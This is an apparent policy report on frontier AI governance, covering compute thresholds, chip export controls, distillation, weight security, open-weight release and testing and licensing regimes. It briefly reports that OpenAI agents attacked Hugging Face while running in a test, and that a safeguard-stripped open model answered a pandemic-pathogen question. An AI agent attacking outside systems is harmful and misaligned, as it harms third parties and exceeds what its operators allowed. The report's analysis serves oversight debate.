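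The European Union sets a lower reporting threshold. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The example cluster would reach that threshold in about three days. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

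American law goes further on foreign customers of cloud services. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries. It has applied since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its main requirement is an export licence, but suppliers cannot tell whether they need one unless the data centre identifies its customers.

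The duty to check therefore extends down the supply chain to data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters should keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if the data centre refuses to provide the information, the law presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This gives data centres a strong incentive to share the information, because one that protects its customers' privacy may be unable to buy chips.

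The rule applies when a data centre gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, which offsets the speed gained by switching to shorter numbers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the threshold to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, or about 2.3% of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold therefore covers customers with far less computing power than they would need to train a frontier model at a single site.

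A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at each one. The rule counts data centres that share workloads as one, but each operator would have to know about the others. Host governments could help fill this gap by keeping their own records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use.

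### The case for watching computing power

Supporters of these measures argue that computing power is easier to observe than algorithms or data, which can be copied without anyone noticing. 100,000 chips take up buildings, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of suppliers. If dangerous abilities also require a lot of computation, a government can learn about nearly every dangerous model by watching a few companies.

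The claim about concentration is well supported for the frontier. One sign is BIS's estimate of no more than fifteen companies. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power available as China. The claim that a dangerous model must always take a large training run is less well supported.

#### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. The estimate is based on more than two hundred language model results from that period. IFP says training efficiency may be improving faster, by at least tenfold a year.

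The difference matters for any fixed threshold. The table shows how soon a developer could use a run of less than 10^26 FLOP to match the 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP model in the earlier example.

| Estimate | Gain per year | FLOP needed after one year | Time until the run falls below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^26 | 23 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 1.1 × 10^26 | 13 months |
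| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 5.9 × 10^25 | 8 months |
| IFP | 10 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6 months |

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and their data end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so their estimates of the pace of progress may be too slow for current models. IFP's figure is more recent but tentative. On either estimate, a fixed computing-power threshold would, within about two years, miss new models that match today's best.

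A government can still use a reporting threshold to learn who reaches a new ability first, because frontier developers usually put the computation they save into larger runs. The threshold is much less useful for identifying who catches up. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, a follower eight months behind would need about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match the example model and would not have to report. If it halves every eight months, the follower would need 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and would still have to report.

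Officials could lower the computing threshold over time. The executive order told the Commerce Department to update its thresholds, and Harris and colleagues expected regulators to do the same. Each reduction would cover more of the developers behind the leading ones, but also more developers of harmless models, and regulators would lose some of the advantage of watching only a few companies.

#### Computation after training

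A model can become more useful when it uses more computation on each answer, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. The draft American rule did not count the computation for either as training. It also left out the computation a company uses for experiments before the final training run. These omissions have become more important because leading companies, according to IFP, now devote more of their computing power to developing new models than to serving customers.

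Reports on clusters are more reliable here than reports on training runs, because a cluster's capacity stays the same however its owner uses it. But they don't show how the owner uses it, so IFP wants companies to publish a breakdown of what their clusters are used for.

#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. IFP says that Chinese companies have used this method to extract abilities from American models with very little computation of their own, because the American developer has already done the expensive reinforcement learning. A distilled model could therefore be far more capable than one would expect from the computation used to train it.

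Computing power still limits what the copier can achieve, because a new model gains less the smaller it is compared with the model it learns from. But a government that watched only large training runs would miss the copying. The company whose model is under attack can notice it more easily, because it can see which accounts send unusual numbers of requests. IFP therefore recommends letting AI companies share information about such attacks without breaking competition law.

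#### Training at many sites

A developer can split a training run between data centres, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, according to its 2023 technical report. Splitting a run would not have exempted the developer from the draft reporting rule, which counted all the operations in a run wherever they took place, but it could have avoided the separate duty to report clusters. Two sites, each with 60,000 of the example chips, would fall below the cluster threshold if the connection between them ran at less than 300 gigabits per second.

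Dispersing a project across several data centres is a more serious problem for intelligence agencies, which cannot rely on the developer's own report. Several ordinary-looking data centres are harder to recognise as one project than a single huge site. Chip registries would help if they tracked chips after the first sale, since spreading chips across sites does not reduce the total number a developer needs.

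#### Business confidentiality

Competitors would benefit from seeing reports on future training runs, and spies could use a list of large clusters and their security measures. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and said it would treat all of it as confidential. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing it unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence, but this does not protect the information from theft.

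The new survey would have required only modest paperwork. BIS expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on it, or about 333 hours each for fifteen companies. The stronger objection is that a single government database would let an attacker find in one place information that is now spread across many firms. BIS asked the public how it should collect and store the reports, but the question remained unresolved when the executive order was revoked.

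## Export controls and other limits on the spread of chips and models

Besides monitoring who has the computing power to train frontier AI, governments can use export controls to limit who gets it. These controls make it illegal to send listed products, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or customers without a licence. Governments have long controlled materials for nuclear and chemical weapons this way. Supporters of AI controls similarly want to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them or handle them carelessly.

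A country can gain AI capability by buying the machines that make advanced chips, buying the chips themselves, or renting computing power from a data centre abroad. A developer can also obtain the stolen or published weights of a finished model, or train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. These routes differ in what the supplier can still do after the transfer.

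| What spreads | What the recipient gains | What the supplier can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | The ability to make chips for years | Withhold parts and servicing |
| Chips | Computing power to train and run models | Refuse further sales |
| Remote access to chips | Computing power while the rental lasts | End the rental |
| Stolen weights | A finished model | Very little |
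| Published weights | A finished model, available to everyone | Very little |
| Answers used for distillation | Part of another model's ability | Close the accounts, though the copied ability remains |

American export controls concentrate on equipment, chips and rented computing, which all depend on physical goods. Model weights are data, so they are much easier to move. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

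### How a chip control works

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia orders servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips. The exporter first checks the chips' total processing performance, the measure of computing power that American rules also use to set the threshold for remote access. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, which is roughly the H200's score.

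The exporter then checks the destination and the customer's owners. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the strictest rules apply to group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA, these are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, so a Beijing firm can't avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

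Malaysia is outside D:5, but since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips there or to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster says there is an exception for customers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale.

When an exporter applies for a licence, BIS follows a stated review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant can give a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing its review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

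Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over goods made outside the United States with certain American technology or equipment. It can therefore regulate a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and a Malaysian company buys.

Enforcement depends heavily on what exporters know about their customers. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what others may send it, but the company's owners can set up another business under a new name. Chip location checks would make diverted shipments easier to detect.

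### American policy from 2022 to 2026

The current controls began on 7 October 2022 with a rule on advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some chip-making equipment. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) was one of two rules that tightened the controls a year later. BIS said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones that matter most for military advantage.

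In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to its export controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the purpose as delaying China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It would have sorted the world into tiers with different licensing terms, and it introduced controls on the weights of some models. Industry and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule, or remove the export classification for model weights, until 19 November 2026, though people often call the May 2025 announcement the repeal.

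#### The H200 sales

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The following month, BIS (2026) moved exports of such chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on total processing performance and move data to and from memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits.

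Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists further conditions. Sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. Laboratories in the United States also had to test the chips first.

Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial. A chip made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States to reach China, and a 25% US import duty applied to eligible H200s.

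The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. Reuters, as cited by Financial Express, found about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending 25 October. It stopped shipping them in November and, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, gave no reason.

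#### Rented chips

The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether that included chips whose computing power a Chinese company rented. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, and data centres there supplied computing power to China.

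The November 2026 rule, which has a threshold of about 750 H100s, also covers chips whose use changes after purchase. A data centre that bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company needs a licence. Existing suppliers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see.

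BIS maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, but that position will be hard to defend. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations. BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. A court could therefore find that the November rule goes beyond current law.

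#### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon settle that question. Three bills on chips and equipment had stalled for more than a year but began moving again in November, amid a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for export violations. Their sponsors want to attach them to the annual defence bill. The last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed in early December, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December 2026.

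- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would extend controls on chip-making equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies, and the administration would then impose the controls on foreign companies.

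The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, so the administration would apparently keep its discretion over H200 sales. The AI Overwatch Act would mainly stop a president from using that discretion to approve better chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added the provisions on overseas data centres but had not endorsed the bills.

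### What the plans recommend

Harris and colleagues wanted the interim supply-chain controls to leave the government able to respond to risks it had not foreseen. The United States and its allies would later set joint controls through an AI Supply Chain Control Regime. Under a common regime, a buyer refused by one ally could not get the same goods from another. The regime would also bind the United States, because loosening its own controls would undermine everyone else's.

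The 2025 White House plan calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls and new controls on the components of chip-making machines. It suggests putting economic pressure on allies that do not adopt matching controls. It also proposes exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to allies. The plan encourages developers to publish open-weight models, on the grounds that these could become a world standard and should reflect American values.

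IFP makes the most specific case for tighter controls. It estimates that existing controls on equipment give the United States 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI computing power. But the United States has only about ten times as much computing power available, because China gets foreign chips through approved sales, smuggling, cloud rental, and factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan that may unknowingly make chips for Chinese front companies.

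Those figures suggest that closing the gaps in chip rules would do more in the short run than slowing Chinese factories further. If China has 10 units of computing power for every 100 in the United States, and its own factories account for only 1 or 2 of those 10, then foreign supply provides 80% to 90% of what China uses. This calculation is rough because it compares yearly production with a stock built up over several years.

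Some of those gaps have narrowed since IFP published its report in August. Nvidia has stopped its licensed H200 shipments, and the November rule limits cloud rental. Advanced designs from unapproved customers are presumed to be controlled AI chips, and the rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

### Where safety and national advantage diverge

Export controls can serve two aims, preventing catastrophe and keeping the United States ahead in AI. These aims often justify the same measures. For example, a government has reason to protect model weights from theft whether it wants to stay ahead of China or fears AI-assisted biological weapons.

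The plans disagree about sales to other countries. The White House sees a customer that builds its data centres with American chips as joining an American system. Every new data centre is also another site to guard and another possible source of rented computing power. Sales can still improve safety if they come with security conditions and the buyer would otherwise use Chinese chips with no conditions.

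The H200 policy shows how the national aim can favour looser controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the sales as a way to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The policy protected supplies to American customers and raised money for the Treasury through the duty, but neither effect makes a model trained on those chips less dangerous.

Controls aimed at China also do not address failures at American companies. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was legally entitled to its chips.

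Companies on both sides of the debate have money at stake. Nvidia lobbied in 2025 against a bill that would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. OpenAI reportedly supports the current push for tighter controls. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many safety warnings are sincere. He adds that companies such as OpenAI are vulnerable to cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese.

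### The safety argument

Chip controls work as a safety measure only if training a frontier model takes scarce chips, the United States and its allies control the supply, China cannot quickly replace that supply, and somebody uses the time gained to make AI safer. If the last condition fails, the controls delay the danger without reducing it.

#### The need for controlled chips

Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to use controlled chips, which is good evidence that the chips matter. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that examined the published weights of leading Chinese models and found numerical patterns suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from export to China. The patterns do not prove smuggling, since a company could have rented the chips abroad, and they do not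 show how many chips crossed the border illegally. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

It is harder to show that a chip shortage causes a long delay. IFP estimates that training efficiency improves at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the computing power could match a frontier model within about 12 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give a slower central estimate, in which the required computation halves every eight months. Matching the model would then take about 27 months.

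The observed gaps are shorter. IFP puts Chinese and open-weight models about eight months behind. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In September 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open-source software, estimated the gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware.

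These estimates may use different tests and compare different models, so they do not prove that the gap has halved. But they all imply that followers catch up faster than one would expect from the shortage of chips alone. Distillation and published research help followers, and American companies do not use all their computing power on one model. Some followers' models may also do better on standard tests than in practical work.

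#### Control of the supply

The supply of chip-making equipment is more concentrated than the supply of chips. The most important equipment is lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes most of the machines whose export is in dispute. Since 2019, the Netherlands has barred ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light. Since 2023, Dutch controls have also covered the best of the older deep-ultraviolet machines. The MATCH Act would restrict most of the remaining deep-ultraviolet machines as well.

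American dominance therefore depends on allied governments, and they object to the bill. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) quotes the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as saying that the United States "is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission has also called on Congress to drop the bill. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and toolmakers use such sales to fund the research that keeps them ahead.

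The bill would give allies eight months to comply. If they did not, the United States could use its authority over foreign goods to compel them, but that would differ from the regime Harris and colleagues proposed. Officials who resent a control have less reason to investigate smugglers, and compulsion also encourages companies in their countries to design American parts out of their products.

Gradual tightening also has a drawback, because buyers stock up while they can. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

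#### Chinese substitutes

China can make AI chips with those machines, but only slowly and at high cost. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of the chips on each silicon wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80%, so a factory has to process twice as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips. David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers could not shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

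*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* cites an average of several estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. The same analysis notes that Huawei planned to release a chip close to the H200 only at the end of 2027, nearly two years after the United States allowed H200 sales. The rule allowing those sales might have let the equivalent of 900,000 H200s into China. With Huawei's output, the total would have been about 1.29 million, or 3.3 times what Huawei could supply alone.

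By these figures, the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were in Hong Kong amounted to about a year and a half of Huawei's production. China's government was itself keeping them out, accepting less computing power now to build up its own industry.

That choice supports the main objection to export controls, which is that they push the targeted country to learn to do without foreign suppliers. Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China grew from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein. Part of that growth might have happened without the controls, since Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

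A broad ban would also affect products that have little to do with frontier AI. China uses deep-ultraviolet machines to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Tighter controls would stop China from expanding that production.

The MATCH Act's sponsors have made one concession. An earlier version would have banned foreign companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one only requires them to get American permission first. One lithography specialist had warned that a complete ban would push ASML's machines and local staff towards a Chinese competitor.

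#### Distillation and theft

A company that cannot buy enough chips to develop an ability itself can try to copy it from another model through distillation. Chip controls hinder this but cannot stop it.

IFP cites a US industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. The figure is hard to check, and the companies behind such estimates would benefit from the protection. IFP also suggests that all its measures together could, at best, extend the lead from the current eight months to more than two years. Countering distillation would bring it to only 15 months, so tighter chip controls and other measures would have to add at least nine more.

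IFP wants the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to set up a partnership with industry and write guidelines on detecting distillation. Detection is difficult because a copier's questions can resemble an ordinary customer's, and a determined copier can spread them over thousands of accounts. A company that blocks suspicious users too readily will turn away paying customers and researchers.

A rival that stole a model's weights would gain more, since it would get the whole model without having to train it. It would still need chips to run the model, and many more to run thousands of copies, but far fewer than it would need to develop the model. IFP thinks well-resourced state-backed attackers can already steal weights, as do many of the companies' own technical staff.

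Security specialists use a five-level scale from RAND, on which levels 4 and 5 are meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. IFP recommends that security agencies and research centres agree on guidelines for reaching those levels and test them in a government facility. If a company developed a model that seemed too dangerous to keep on its own premises, it could move the weights to this facility. RAND estimates that a trial version would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million.

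One protective measure is to limit how fast data can leave a data centre. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. A limit of one megabyte per second would stretch this to more than 11 days and give defenders time to notice. An insider with a portable drive could still get around the limit, so the facility would have to control people and devices as well.

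#### The use of the time gained

The premise that someone will use the extra time for safety has the least evidence. IFP argues that a longer lead would make it easier for companies to move computing power from automated AI research to safety and security work. But an American company with a lead over China would still face American competitors, which may be only weeks behind. Without a rule or an agreement between them, each company could use the extra months to build a more capable model.

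Defenders can make better use of a delay when they know what is coming. IFP estimated in August 2026 that by the end of the year Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That left American companies and agencies about four months to find and repair weak software, and the delay helps little unless they do so. Developing new medicines and building the factories to make them takes longer, so a delay of a few months is less useful against biological weapons.

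### Open-weight release

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone what the other controls try to protect. Harris and colleagues described the AI supply chain as especially prone to proliferation when models are open-access. The German news site The Decoder reported that their plan recommended banning the release of open-source models.

The argument for keeping a model's weights private is that the developer can then watch for dangerous requests, close a criminal's account, repair a flaw or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for copies that other people hold. A government that discovers a danger after publication can order the original page taken down, but has no practical way to find every downloaded copy.

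Built-in safeguards do not solve the problem, because people with access to a model's weights can remove them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, explains in *Public safety* that this takes far less money and skill than training a new model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that it sometimes takes minutes. A researcher asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered, though this does not show that the instructions would have worked.

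Testing an open model can be useful even if criminals will use a different version from the one tested, because testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can then do. If the stripped model gives no serious help with a weapon, its weak safeguards matter less.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that studies extinction risk from AI, points out that such tests can miss abilities that a model gains after release through new prompting methods, added software tools or further training. A developer can then restrict a closed model, but tests of an open model have to cover everything that users will later learn to do with it.

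#### The British proposal

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in British law. The committee wants a new regulator that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment and suspend services whose risks nobody can control, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator would have to act before an open-weight model is published, because suspending the developer's service would not stop copies that others had already downloaded.

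The committee acknowledged that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. It singled out Chinese open-weight models as cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. A British regulator could tell a London cloud company to stop hosting such a model, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing one and would struggle to find a criminal who ran a copy on private computers in Britain.

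#### The case for openness

Anyone can adapt open models and run them on their own hardware, so a hospital could use one without sending patient records to an outside company. Researchers can also examine how they work. NTIA's *Policy approaches* warned that restricting their publication could slow research on safety and security and drive talent and investment to countries with looser rules.

Competition with China is another argument. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese models as the global default for open-weight AI, although tests found them far easier to manipulate than American ones. Better American alternatives would help businesses that want secure software, but they would not protect anyone from attackers, who can choose any model and remove its safeguards.

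The institute, a free-market think tank, proposes granting AI companies the exemption from competition law that they want so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. IFP supports a similar exemption without a duty to publish. The institute's proposal depends on evaluators being able to refuse a release even when a company has promised one, and MIRI's point about later discoveries still applies to any model that passes.

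The harm a model's release adds depends on what others would publish anyway. If a Chinese company will release an equally capable model four months later, an American release brings the danger forward by four months. Those months matter a lot for hacking, because defenders can use them to repair software. If nobody else is close, the American release could bring the danger forward by years. A release policy could therefore be reasonable for a model behind the frontier but reckless for the most capable one.

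*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes acting on this difference through tiers of release, based on a rigorous assessment of each model's risk. A developer might give vetted researchers access to the weights before deciding whether to publish them, and keep the most dangerous models closed. This requires shared standards for what counts as too dangerous, and *Beyond the Binary* found that developers and governments had not adopted any.

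## Safety tests, audits and licenses for frontier models

Any policy that treats the most dangerous models differently needs someone to decide which models those are. Today the developer usually decides. The plans would give outsiders more say, and their options range from the least binding to the most:

- Voluntary testing: the developer may let a government test its model, and may ignore the result.
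- Mandatory disclosure: the developer must publish how it manages risk, and can be penalised for breaking its own rules.
- Mandatory independent audit: an outsider checks whether the developer does what it claims.
- Approval before release: the developer may not offer the model until a regulator agrees.
- Approval before training: the developer needs permission before there is a model to test.
- Prohibition: nobody may train a model above a set limit, or build one with certain abilities.

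Licensing, as the plans use the word, covers approval before release and approval before training.

### Voluntary testing

The United States relies on voluntary testing, under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency runs classified tests, and the government gets up to 30 days to review an unreleased model before the developer can share it with other "trusted partners". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

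Some officials had publicly compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that both the May draft and the final order rule this out by stating that nothing in them authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Other officials had wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, and the final order is close to that version.

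Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes it as a continuation of the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from developers in 2023, now focused on cybersecurity and national security. A review focused on hacking may reveal little about whether people could lose control of a model.

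Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that they briefed a handful of companies at a meeting on 4 August. Companies that were not invited must decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they may not know. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

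The order's text does not support that description, but companies can find it hard to refuse a voluntary scheme. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic by labelling it a "supply chain risk". Axios reported that the leading companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures. The terms have not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials are asking for more than the order allows.

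The government may also lack the staff to test models thoroughly. The Commerce Department's testing unit gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The British institute is better funded but has no legal power over developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block releases that pose unacceptable risks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in November 2026 that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. For now, he is offering companies the institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

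### Disclosure and audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models accept much the same duties. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that these rules add legal consequences to previously voluntary frameworks, but leave companies to write the frameworks and verify their own compliance.

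A company can therefore comply by promising little, although disclosure makes weak promises visible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and found that seven gave internal audit no role. Several companies measured their risk against what competitors were doing, so if one lowered its standards, others could follow without breaking their frameworks.

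An audit goes further because someone outside the company examines the evidence. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law would build on California's and New York's laws and on Illinois's audit measure, SB 315.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI's auditors would check whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. If the framework committed the company to testing whether each model could help with biological weapons, the auditor could confirm that the company ran the test but would have no authority to say that it was too easy. Khan suggests that companies also file an unredacted report with a regulator, who could check for omissions.

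The six companies behind the Accord have promised to hire external auditors, but no law obliges them to hold back a model that an auditor criticises. The companies may also gain influence over the standards their auditors apply. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. An auditor has reasons to be lenient if the company pays it and the industry sets its standards.

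The UK committee report proposes a legal basis for outside checks. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company set its own safety threshold and judged whether it had met it. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, whereas an annual audit might not catch the change for months.

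### Approval before release

OpenAI's proposal would require a government test before release, but the government could not block a model because of a bad result. The company could also release the model if the testers missed a deadline. If two companies submitted models in the same month and the testing unit had staff for only one, the other model could be released without a completed test. Khan concludes that the test would bind developers only as far as the unit's capacity allowed.

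Anthropic's proposal, modelled on aviation oversight, would let the government block a model that failed its tests, or reverse a release. Aircraft inspectors have decades of agreed methods for testing wings and engines, but Khan found no agreed way to measure loss of control, or AI systems' progress in building better AI systems.

Both companies have since gone further in supporting regulation. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* describes a later OpenAI document that called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and conditions under which development should slow or stop. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of frontier development.

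The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but it does not require approval before release. The European Commission can run its own evaluation and, if it finds a serious risk, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission therefore has more power than the American testing unit, but it may have to act after people have started using the model.

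A rule about release also doesn't cover what happens inside the company. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were running in a test, so no release decision could have stopped them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use as a separate gap from the lack of safety evidence before release. The regulator it proposes could pause high-risk training and testing as well as delay a launch.

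### Approval before training

The Gladstone plan would apply controls earliest. Harris and colleagues proposed a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, that would license the development of advanced models as well as their deployment. If contingency planners needed 18 months to prepare for a dangerous new ability, the agency would try to ensure that no unlicensed actor could reach that ability in less time.

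To show how this might work, the plan sorted models into tiers. Reviewers of the full document report that the regulated tiers started at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The last column below shows how long 1,000 chips would take to reach each threshold if each ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Tier starts at | Reason for the tier in the plan's example | Time for 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
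| 10^23 FLOP | The model may be capable enough to need checking | 3 days |
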